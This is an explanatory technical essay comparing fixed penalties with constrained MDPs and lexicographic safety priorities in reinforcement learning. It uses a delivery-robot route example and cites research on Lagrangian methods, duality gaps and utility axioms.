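At a penalty of 80 the totals are −6 for Fast, −3 for Middle and 2 for Slow, so the robot takes Slow. Slow satisfies the limit, but so does Middle, which earns 5, and so does choosing between Fast and Slow by a coin toss, which earns 6. The robot therefore gives up three-fifths of the reward from Middle, or two-thirds of the reward from the coin toss. The theorem guarantees only that the optimum of the penalised problem is permissible, and a better permissible policy may exist.

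The loss is smaller when the limit allows some entries over a longer run. Suppose a shift consists of ten trips and the limit is one entry per shift. The bound is then about 413. With a penalty that high, the best policy takes Fast until the robot first enters the room and Slow after that. It earns about 55.7 per shift and never enters more than once. A robot that tosses a coin between Fast and Slow before every trip earns 60, but it meets the limit only on average.

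Jiang and colleagues also show that an infinite penalty turns the problem into one in which every run must stay within the limit. This is sensible for an electric car that must never run out of charge between stations, but it fails if no policy can rule out a violation. If Slow had even a 0.001 probability of entering the forbidden room, an infinite penalty per entry would give all three routes a total of minus infinity, and the robot would have no reason to prefer Slow to Fast.

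*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares its method with an earlier one by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds its budget. The newer method keeps the reward bounded because its proofs about reward and constraint violation during learning require it. In practice, Jiang and colleagues lower their penalty during training so that the policy doesn't become too cautious. They multiply it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost in recent runs is within the limit, down to a set minimum.

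Large penalties can also stop an agent from learning its task. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, trained simulated robots on 15 standard control tasks and penalised them for large movements. With a penalty weight of 1.0, the ordinary algorithm failed to learn several tasks, including making a two-legged figure run. It earned most of its reward by keeping its movements small. This happens because an agent that cannot yet do the task gains little by moving and is penalised for every movement, so staying still earns more reward than anything else it has tried.

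Freitag and colleagues then trained agents on the task alone before adding the penalty. At the same weight of 1.0, these agents did as well or better at the task in nearly every case. Better policies therefore existed under the full reward, but the ordinary algorithm had failed to find them. Small movements are a preference, not a safety requirement, but the same difficulty affected collisions. In a separate test with a mobile robot, they left out a collision penalty because it mainly discouraged exploration and did not improve the final policies.

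### Objections to using constraints instead

Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections to their own position:

- **Some quantities are not requirements.** Designers may want to discourage large movements without having any threshold in mind. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty is better in such cases, since a limit would draw a line that the problem doesn't contain.
- **Penalties are convenient.** They give a single objective that works with ordinary training software. Ramirez and colleagues reply that methods with an adjustable multiplier can keep most of the same software. In their timings, these methods took 5.2% longer per run on the classification task and 1.6% longer on the digit task.
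- **Penalties often work well enough.** With moderate tuning, a designer may get an acceptable balance. Their reply is that an acceptable balance is not the same as meeting a non-negotiable requirement.
- **Constrained training is difficult.** Estimates of the cost are noisy, and training may oscillate or diverge. Fixing this can add settings that also need tuning. They answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and irregular, and that a fixed penalty moves the difficulty into the choice of coefficient.
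- **A model may meet the limit in training and break it in use.** They accept this, but point out that a penalty doesn't solve the problem either.

The fourth objection is the most serious for someone building an agent. Ramirez and colleagues concede that current constrained methods often need adjustment to work. Their experiments also use small models trained on fixed data, where a given model's cost is easy to calculate. A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its cost from its own behaviour, which changes throughout training. The argument that a penalty doesn't state the requirement applies to both settings, but the finding that 15 of 20 step sizes worked may not hold for reinforcement learning.

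### What a single reward can't express

The penalties so far have combined one reward with one cost, but a reward could be designed in other ways. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) examines whether this covers constrained problems and concludes that they cannot in general be turned into ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions.

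His example has two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay there or move right, and an agent on the right stays there. Only the first step counts. Moving right earns 1 under the main reward but −1 under a second reward, whose average must be at least 0. Staying on the left earns 0 under both rewards, and staying on the right earns 1 under both.

Suppose the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time. If it always moves right, the second reward averages −0.5 and breaks the constraint. If it never moves, it satisfies the constraint but the main reward averages only 0.25. The best policy is to move right with probability 1/3. The main reward then averages 0.5 and the second reward exactly 0.

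An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so under any single reward for this example, at least one of "always move" and "never move" must be optimal. A reward can at best make the right policy tie with a wrong one. For example, if the two rewards are added with equal weight, moving right earns 0, the same as staying, so every policy is optimal, including the one that breaks the constraint.

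The delivery robot has the same problem if it is allowed to choose its route at random. At a penalty of 40, Fast, Slow and the coin toss between them all have a total of 2. An algorithm that only maximizes the total may therefore return Fast, which enters the room twice as often as the limit allows. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough.

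*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical example. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by choosing at random between the two available moves at each step. No fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably produces that policy. If the weights favour one of the two regions, the agent stays there, and if all three places have equal weight, every policy scores the same.

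In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) make a broader claim about goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, among which they include constrained problems. However, their lemma states only that for some MDP and some convex goal, no stationary reward (one that stays the same over time) has exactly the same optimal policies. Their example is a goal of spreading visits as evenly as possible, not a constraint. The lemma doesn't show that every constrained problem lacks an equivalent reward, and some clearly have one. For example, if the limit on entries is zero, a penalty above 40 correctly selects Slow.

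Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a stronger result under the stricter requirement that a reward rank all policies correctly, not just the best one. They require this because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others affects which policy the designer gets. Their rule for a constraint ranks policies that meet the limit above those that break it. It orders the first group by task reward and the second by how badly they break the limit.

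With a limit of 0.10, this rule ranks Middle first, Slow second and Fast third. No fixed penalty gives this ranking, because it would have to be below 30 to put Middle above Slow and above 40 to put Slow above Fast. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward gives the required ranking of all policies, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single reward can give the ranking a constraint requires only in special cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or when the task reward and the constraint already rank policies identically.

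Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. For the delivery robot, a reward of 1 for taking Middle and 0 for anything else would work. But to write that reward, the designers must already know that the robot should take Middle.

These results assume a fixed set of states and actions. Jiang and colleagues instead add the cost so far to the state, which lets a single reward function assign different values to the first and second entries in a shift. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state, so the weights on the constraints keep changing while the agent acts.

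## Setting a limit on the cost

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent maximises expected task reward while its expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms have no way to handle the condition on the right. The usual solution is to combine the two numbers in a Lagrangian, with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ as the weight on the cost:

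$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

As long as $\lambda$ stays the same, this is the fixed-penalty objective plus the constant $\lambda d$, and an ordinary algorithm can maximise it. The designer chooses the limit $d$, but training adjusts $\lambda$ towards a suitable value, raising it while the cost is above $d$ and lowering it while the cost is below.

### One round of training

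Training repeats three steps, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, carry out in this order:

1. The agent acts with its current policy. The program records the rewards and costs and estimates the expected cost from them, written $\hat{J}_c$.
2. The program updates the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
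3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly in the direction that increases $J_r - \lambda J_c$.

Other versions update the policy before the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues also divide the total in step 3 by $1 + \lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause large changes to the policy and destabilise learning.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.10 entries per trip and a step size of 100, and the multiplier starts at 5. For simplicity, assume that the cost estimates are exact and that the robot always switches immediately to the best route for the current multiplier.

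| Round | Multiplier | Route | Entry probability minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Fast | +0.10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | Fast | +0.10 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | Fast | +0.10 | 35 |
| 4 | 35 | Fast | +0.10 | 45 |
| 5 | 45 | Slow | −0.10 | 35 |
| 6 | 35 | Fast | +0.10 | 45 |
| 7 | 45 | Slow | −0.10 | 35 |

From round 4 the robot alternates between Fast and Slow. As with a fixed penalty, it never takes Middle. In the long run it earns an average of 6 per trip and enters the room on 10% of trips, but no single round's policy has those figures. If the designers stop after round 6 and keep the current policy, they get Fast, which has twice the permitted risk.

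### Oscillation and how to damp it

A real agent also takes time to respond to a new multiplier. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' task of dividing time between three places, the multiplier for one place passed the value at which the agent should start staying there about 382,000 runs into training. The agent had to relearn what to do, so its policy did not change until about run 390,000, and the multiplier kept growing in the meantime.

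Stooke and colleagues explain the resulting oscillation with control theory. The ordinary multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The total grows while the cost is above the limit, so it is highest just as the cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the total takes time to shrink.

Their solution is to use a PID controller, a standard device in engineering, which adds two terms to the running total:

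$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, and $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$, which cannot fall below zero. The last term, $\partial$, is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients, and setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method.

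For example, suppose all three coefficients are 100, the running total is 0.30, and the robot's entry rate rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The running total becomes 0.40, and the controller sets the multiplier to $10 + 40 + 5 = 55$, compared with 40 for the ordinary method. If the entry rate falls to 0.08 in the next round, the controller's multiplier drops from 55 to 36, while the ordinary method's drops only from 40 to 38.

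Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals and avoid hazards. With the ordinary method, costs overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. The proportional term $K_P \Delta$ reduced violations during training in all four environments they studied in detail, over a wide range of $K_I$ values. A large $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

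Stooke and colleagues also found that training is sensitive to units. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right multiplier becomes 10 times larger, and settings that used to work may fail. They fixed this by scaling the cost's contribution to each policy update to match the size of the reward's contribution. Training then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

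A later comparison was less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID method and the ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. These are the costs for a simulated car during training:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |
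| Saute RL | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The PID method had a lower mean cost than the ordinary multiplier, but higher costs in its worst 1% of runs. Saute RL, which is designed to keep every run within its budget, had far lower costs on all three measures. Each paper compares its own method with rivals, so neither comparison is enough to tell how much a PID controller would help on a new task.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

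With a limit of 0.10, the best single route is Middle, which earns 5, but choosing between Fast and Slow by coin toss earns 6 on average at the same risk. A robot that takes Fast with probability $p$ and Slow otherwise enters the room with probability $0.20p$ and earns an average of $2 + 8p$ per trip, so the coin toss, with $p = 0.5$, exactly meets the limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the optimal policy for a CMDP is often random. Changing $p$ moves the robot along the straight line from Slow to Fast, which passes above Middle.

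The coin toss meets the limit only on average, because half the trips have a risk of 0.20 and the other half have none. Over 1,000 trips the expected number of entries is 100, the same as for Middle, but they all happen on the roughly 500 trips that use Fast. This may not matter if the only consequence of an entry is some cleaning. It matters if each delivery is for a different customer and the building's managers have promised each of them a risk of at most 0.10. In that case, the designers should remove Fast from the robot's options, which makes Middle the best policy.

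The optimal policy can also depend on where runs start. Both $J_r$ and $J_c$ are averages over the starting states, so a low cost from one starting point allows more violations from another. Suppose half of all trips start at a second depot, whose only route never enters the room. The robot can then take Fast on every trip from the first depot, because the overall average is still 0.10. If all trips start at the first depot, it can take Fast only half the time.

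In a CMDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state can depend on how often runs start in other states. A change in how often runs start in each state may therefore break the constraint even if the policy stays the same. For example, if the first depot's share of trips rises from 50% to 80%, a robot that always takes Fast from there will enter the room on 16% of all trips.

### What zero duality gap guarantees

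The Lagrangian method maximises a different quantity from the original problem, so it isn't obvious that the two have the same solution. For any multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the best reward within the limit, because a policy within the limit loses nothing from the penalty term. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that reward.

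For the delivery robot, the bound at multiplier $\lambda$ is the largest of three totals, one for each route:

$$\max\big(10 - 0.10\lambda,\ \ 5,\ \ 2 + 0.10\lambda\big)$$

It is lowest at $\lambda = 40$, where it equals 6. The coin toss also earns 6, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to keep to a single route, the best permissible reward would be 5 and the gap would be 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded, policies can randomise, and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

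Their proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy with exactly those frequencies, and its expected reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. A graph of the best expected reward against the limit therefore never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. A standard result in optimisation then implies that the gap is zero.

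The theorem has several limits that matter in practice:

- **A limit of zero.** No policy can have a cost below zero, so none meets this limit with room to spare. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a constraint that forbids all violations.
- **Neural networks.** A network can represent only some policies. If it can approximate every policy to within an error $\epsilon$, the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ for a discount factor of 0.99. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks in use don't approximate every policy, because they output only an average action and sometimes a variance. Such a network cannot represent a coin toss between two very different actions.
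- **Imperfect training.** The proof that training converges assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for every multiplier.

Paternain and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that has to cross a river on a grid. The shortest path uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the exact best policy for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly when they made a single policy update instead, but the agent learned to use the safe bridge either way. With a very coarse representation of the policy, the agent failed to learn the task.

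Even with a gap of zero, Fast, Slow and the coin toss are still tied at $\lambda = 40$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues discuss two solutions. The designer can save policies throughout training and choose among them at random, but this may mean storing a very large number of networks. Alternatively, the agent can keep updating the multiplier after training and switch policies as it changes.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the second method meets the limits in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the agent can break a limit for a while and make up for it later. The agent must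 also keep measuring its cost after training, so the delivery robot would still need a working door sensor.

### Reward constrained policy optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) developed an earlier version of this kind of training, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO). At each step the agent receives the reward $r - \lambda c$. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much of this combined reward will follow from each state, and the agent uses the predictions to improve its policy.

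A critic of this kind needs a total that builds up step by step. Some constraints, such as a limit on a robot's average torque (the turning force of its motors), do not have this form. RCPO therefore uses the discounted sum of the costs to guide the policy, but updates the multiplier using the actual constraint. The critic learns fastest and the multiplier changes most slowly. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier may allow many policies to break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

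Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that any policy whose discounted cost can't be reduced by small changes already meets the limit. This is plausible for torque, since a robot can always stop using its motors, but a designer would have to justify it for other constraints.

"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, RCPO, on six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average torque, and compared it with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The last two columns below show the fixed weight with the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit.

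| Robot | RCPO torque | RCPO reward | Fixed-weight torque | Fixed-weight reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 591.6 | 24.6% | 3364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1138.5 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none | none |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1547.1 | 13.87% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1031.5 | 16.6% | 1012.2 |

RCPO came close to the limit without anyone choosing a weight for each robot, and it usually got more reward than the fixed weights that met the limit. But three of its six results are slightly above 25%, which Tessler and colleagues describe as "near feasible". For Walker, the agent with no penalty met the limit and got over five times as much reward. The four fixed weights are also far apart, so a finer search might have found better ones.

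### Learning the preference between objectives

The multiplier can also be described as a preference between two objectives. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) treats the task reward and each cost as separate objectives. Its framework, Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), learns which preference between the objectives leads to a policy that meets the constraints, and trains the policy for that preference at the same time.

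A designer using LP3 has to choose one method for learning the preference and another for training the policy given that preference. One pair of choices gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. A multiplier of 40 is the same as weighting the task reward by 1/41 and the cost by 40/41, or about 2.4% and 97.6%. Raising the multiplier shifts more of the weight to the cost. These percentages depend on the units of the reward and the cost, however, so they do not mean that avoiding the room is 40 times as important as making deliveries.

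Other choices give new algorithms, which Huang and colleagues report perform better. One learns a set of policies that meet the constraint, for cases where the designer does not know the exact limit in advance. For the delivery robot, the set might contain policies with entry probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which could earn up to 4, 6 and 8 per trip. The building's managers could then compare these policies before choosing a limit.

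### A task made only of constraints

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and sets the task reward to zero. It states everything the robot has to do as a constraint, and the multipliers serve as the weights that a designer would otherwise tune by hand.

Each constraint has a function whose expected total must be at least zero. To limit the probability of an event to 0.10, the function equals −0.90 when the event happens and 0.10 when it doesn't. Its expected value is then at least zero if and only if the probability is at most 0.10. Ishihara and colleagues provide functions for limiting a probability or an average value, at one chosen moment or over a whole run.

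A constraint on an event over a whole run limits the share of time steps at which the event happens, with later steps counting for less, rather than the share of runs in which it happens at least once. A robot that spends one step in a hundred inside the forbidden room can meet a limit of 0.10 even if it enters the room on every run. The two kinds of limit are equivalent only when set to zero.

Ishihara and colleagues used the method to teach Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up from random starting poses. The constraints required the robot to finish in the right pose with its body level, and to avoid falling, touching the floor with its body or swinging its legs faster than 2 radians per second. They also tried five hand-written reward functions. None taught the robot to reach the upright pose, though they do not claim that every reward function would fail. In simulation,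 the method succeeded using only the constraints on the final pose and on falling. A policy trained with all the constraints worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses they tested.

The paper's own algorithm and an existing one, SAC-Lagrangian, both learned the task, but PPO-Lagrangian did not. With all the constraints in place, the robot's body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the permitted probability was 0.

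Because the reward is zero, all policies that meet the constraints rank equally. If the delivery robot must earn at least 5 per trip and enter the room on at most 10% of trips, Middle and the coin toss rank equally, even though the coin toss earns 6. Ishihara and colleagues recommend combining constraints with a reward when the task is to maximise something, such as walking speed.

### Choosing the limit

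A designer can set the limit by deciding how much harm is tolerable over a fixed period. If 20 entries a month are tolerable and the robot makes 1,000 trips a month, the limit is 0.02 entries per trip. The robot can then take Fast on one trip in ten and earn 2.8 on average. If every trip has to meet the limit separately, the designer should remove any route whose risk exceeds it.

Discounting can make the limit weaker than it looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, an entry 200 steps into a run adds only 0.13 to the discounted cost. A robot that enters the room once in every run, always at step 200, would stay within a limit of 0.20. Stooke and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the undiscounted cost of each run.

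The limit used in training should also leave a margin for error. If earlier trials exceeded their limit by up to 0.02, the designers can train with a limit of 0.08 to meet a requirement of 0.10. For the delivery robot, this lowers the best possible reward from 6 to 5.2. The final multiplier shows whether the limit has any effect. If the multiplier settles at zero, the agent would probably behave the same way without the constraint.

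### When no policy can meet the limit

Suppose the managers enlarge the forbidden room, and the entry probabilities rise to 0.32 for Fast, 0.22 for Middle and 0.12 for Slow. No policy can now meet a limit of 0.10. With a step size of 100, the multiplier rises by 2 every round even when the robot takes Slow, so it grows without bound. In the theory of Paternain and colleagues, the multiplier for an impossible constraint is infinite. The robot ends up taking Slow on every trip because task reward hardly affects its choice. This may be a sensible fallback, but the entry probability is still above the limit.

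Many programs cap the multiplier to keep training stable, but the cap can make the result much worse. If the cap is 30, the robot takes Fast on every trip and enters the room 32% of the time. Designers should therefore record the multiplier during training and check whether it has reached its cap.

A multiplier can keep rising even when the limit is achievable. With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never decrease, because the cost is never below the limit. The agent may also be learning slowly. In the Tachyon 3 experiment, the multipliers for the final pose, body contact and leg swing kept rising throughout training, while the multiplier for falling soon levelled off. A simple check is to train an agent only to minimise the cost. If that agent meets the limit, the limit is achievable. If it doesn't, either the limit is impossible or the training is inadequate.

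When two constraints conflict, which one is violated can depend on their units. Suppose the original delivery robot must earn at least 7 per trip and enter the room on at most 10% of trips. It can't do both, since the most it can earn within the limit is 6. If both constraints have multipliers with the same step size and the task reward is set to zero, the robot ends up taking Fast on about 62% of trips. It earns almost exactly 7 but enters the room on 12.5% of trips, violating the safety limit. If the designers count entries per 1,000 trips instead of per trip, the same procedure keeps entries at about 10% of trips and the robot earns about 6.

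## What strict priority commits one to

When two limits conflict, the units they are measured in may determine which one the robot breaks. *LPPG-RL* (2025) cites such conflicts as a reason to rank the objectives, so that the designer decides beforehand which one comes first.

The general rule compares two lists of numbers from left to right, and the first entry that differs settles the order, as with words in a dictionary. If each route has the list (−risk, reward), the three routes are

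$$\text{Fast: } (-0.20,\ 10) \qquad \text{Middle: } (-0.10,\ 5) \qquad \text{Slow: } (0,\ 2)$$

Slow ranks first, Middle second and Fast third. Fast would still be last if it earned a million per trip.

For three routes, a single score can reproduce this ranking, such as 3 for Slow, 2 for Middle and 1 for Fast. This stops working when the risk can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose a formula scored every combination of risk and reward in the right order. At each level of risk, take one policy that earns 1 and another that earns 2. The second must score higher, so there is a gap between their scores. Gaps for different levels of risk can't overlap, because both policies at the lower risk must outscore both at the higher risk. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of risk would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions,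 so no such formula exists.

### Four axioms, and what happens without one

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility. Their theorem requires four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
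- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity makes one number per outcome enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to build the utility from break-even probabilities. Suppose the building's managers consider a clean slow trip exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of a clean fast trip and a 5% chance of an entry. The clean fast trip then gets a utility of 1, the entry 0 and the clean slow trip 0.95. In units of task reward, an entry is then 160 worse than a clean fast trip. Anyone who accepts Continuity therefore accepts that such an exchange rate exists, even if they can't say what it is.

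In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that a person who satisfies the three axioms other than Continuity still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. According to *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989), if there are finitely many possible outcomes, the list always needs fewer entries than there are outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, it may have to be infinitely long unless a further axiom rules this out.

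Adding a multiple of an earlier number in the list to a later one does not change the ranking. For example, if the designers subtracted a penalty of 50 per entry from the task reward, the lists would become (−0.20, 0), (−0.10, 0) and (0, 2), in the same order as before. The penalty is redundant because the second number counts only when the risks are equal, and the expected penalties are then equal too.

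### An outcome that nothing can offset

Hausner's theorem doesn't tell a designer how long the list is or what its entries mean. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, add an axiom that settles both. They assume one unsafe outcome, written $o^\dagger$. Their Safety First axiom requires that for any safe gambles $p$ and $q$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \ \prec\ q$$

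where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even the smallest chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. This breaks Continuity. A clean fast trip is better than a clean slow trip, which is better than an entry. But if the fast trip carries any chance of an entry, it is worse than the slow trip, and with no chance it is better. No probability in between makes the two equal.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the utility has exactly two parts if Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes and those outcomes aren't all equally good. A safe outcome has utility (0, its ordinary utility), and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). The average of the first numbers is the probability of safety minus 1. The average of the second numbers is the expected utility given safety, multiplied by the probability of safety. They describe it as just the expected utility given safety,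 but this doesn't affect the ranking, because the second numbers matter only when the probabilities of safety are equal.

The same structure is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Blume and colleagues describe an example from work by the economist John Chipman, in which an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth.

A designer who accepts both Safety First and Independence must always prefer the lower risk, however high both risks are. Safety First only compares safe gambles with unsafe ones, so a designer might accept it without having a view on whether a risk of 0.10 is always better than a risk of 0.20. But Middle and Fast both include a 0.10 chance of an entry, and Independence allows the designer to remove this shared part from both sides. That leaves a clean trip on Middle against a trip on Fast with a one-in-nine chance of an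 entry. Safety First ranks the clean trip higher, so the designer must prefer Middle.

For tasks with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events don't change preferences about the future, which implies that nothing after the unsafe event matters. A robot that has entered the room once during a shift has no reason to avoid entering again. If every entry does harm, the first number should instead be the expected number of entries. According to Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, some proponents of strict priority make a similar distinction in the philosophy of catastrophic risk. They minimise the expected number of catastrophes, unless a single catastrophe would make everything afterwards irrelevant, in which case they minimise its probability.

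### How this differs from a limit

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under strict priority, a finite problem always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and never needs to choose at random. A CMDP guarantees neither property. In the example with two depots, the limit let the robot take Fast more often from the first depot when more trips started at the second. Under strict priority, the robot always takes Slow from the first depot.

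The proof assumes that later events count for less in every component of the list. But in the two-part safety utility, entering the room counts fully whenever it happens, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the case that motivated it. The result probably still holds if later task rewards count for less, because a designer could discard every action that leads to more than the lowest attainable risk and then solve an ordinary problem with the actions that remain. Discounting the risk as well would satisfy the assumption, but it would treat entering the room later as less serious.

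Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the difference through the axioms. Strict priority breaks only Continuity, whereas a CMDP can break both Continuity and Independence. They use a small invented environment, but the delivery routes show the same thing. With a limit of 0.10 entries per trip, Slow ranks above Fast, because Fast breaks the limit. Now mix each of them half and half with Slow:

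| Plan | Reward | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Fast | 10 | 0.20 | no |
| Half Slow, half Slow | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Half Fast, half Slow | 6 | 0.10 | yes |

The order reverses, which Independence forbids. This is odd because the plan that always takes Slow is at least as good whichever way the coin lands. If the coin comes up for Slow, both plans take Slow. If it comes up the other way, one plan takes Slow and the other takes Fast, and Slow ranks higher under the limit. Yet before the outcome is known, the other plan ranks higher under the limit.

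Continuity fails too. Middle ranks above Slow, and Slow above Fast. Adding even a tiny share of Fast to Middle breaks the limit and drops the mixture below Slow, so no mixture of Middle and Fast is exactly as good as Slow. (The printed example for Continuity in Bowling and colleagues names the wrong history as the one that breaks the constraint, but the argument works with the right one.)

Breaking Independence isn't a mistake if only the total number of entries matters, as a limit on the average implies. The argument against breaking it is stronger when each customer bears the risk of a single trip.

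### Very small risks

Suppose the designers find a fourth route, Detour, which earns 9 per trip and enters the room with probability 0.001. Strict priority still selects Slow. The robot gives up 7 per trip to avoid one entry in 1,000 trips, or 7,000 per avoided entry, compared with only 40 when it chooses Slow over Fast. If Detour's risk were one in a million, strict priority would still select Slow, giving up 7 million per avoided entry, and no larger amount would change the selection.

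A tiny change in the estimates can also flip the choice. If Slow's risk turned out to be 0.0011, strict priority would select Detour. A test could easily miss a difference this small, since Detour has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an entry.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every theory with absolute priorities has trouble with small probabilities. It can respond to them in three ways:

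- **Let any risk count.** Almost every action has some chance of going wrong, so the theory becomes absurdly demanding. Suppose that Slow has a one-in-a-billion chance of an entry, and that staying in the depot earns nothing but has no risk. Strict priority then keeps the robot in the depot forever.
- **Count only certain violations.** Very little is certain, so the priority almost never applies.
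- **Count only risks above a threshold.** Two actions can each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together. With a threshold of 0.001 per trip, every trip on Detour is permissible, but 1,000 such trips have a 63% chance of at least one entry.

One answer to the third problem is to apply the threshold to the whole series of actions. Huemer objects that this would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials will almost certainly punish someone innocent. Applying the threshold to each person's risk has worse results. A threshold of 10% would forbid an attack with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person, but could permit destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, because each resident's risk would be 10%.

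Huemer prefers to give each violation a large but finite weight and multiply that weight by the violation's probability. In reinforcement learning this is a fixed penalty, and it works well on these four routes, where any penalty between about 5 and 7,000 per entry selects Detour. The designers don't need the exact exchange rate if they are sure it lies within that range. But with a fixed penalty, a change in the rewards can still change how much risk the robot takes.

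Stefánsson raises a different difficulty, about where the unsafe outcome begins. Suppose a government decides that no economic benefit can justify any risk of $x$ patients needing intensive care, but that some benefit could justify $x - 1$. If even the least reliable adviser predicts $x$ patients, the policy has to change, although one more patient makes little difference to society. Similarly, the robot would have to give up any number of deliveries to avoid putting a wheel one centimetre over the threshold of the room, but would give no weight to stopping one centimetre short. Making the boundary vague doesn't help, because the rule can then lead to circular choices or forbid every option.

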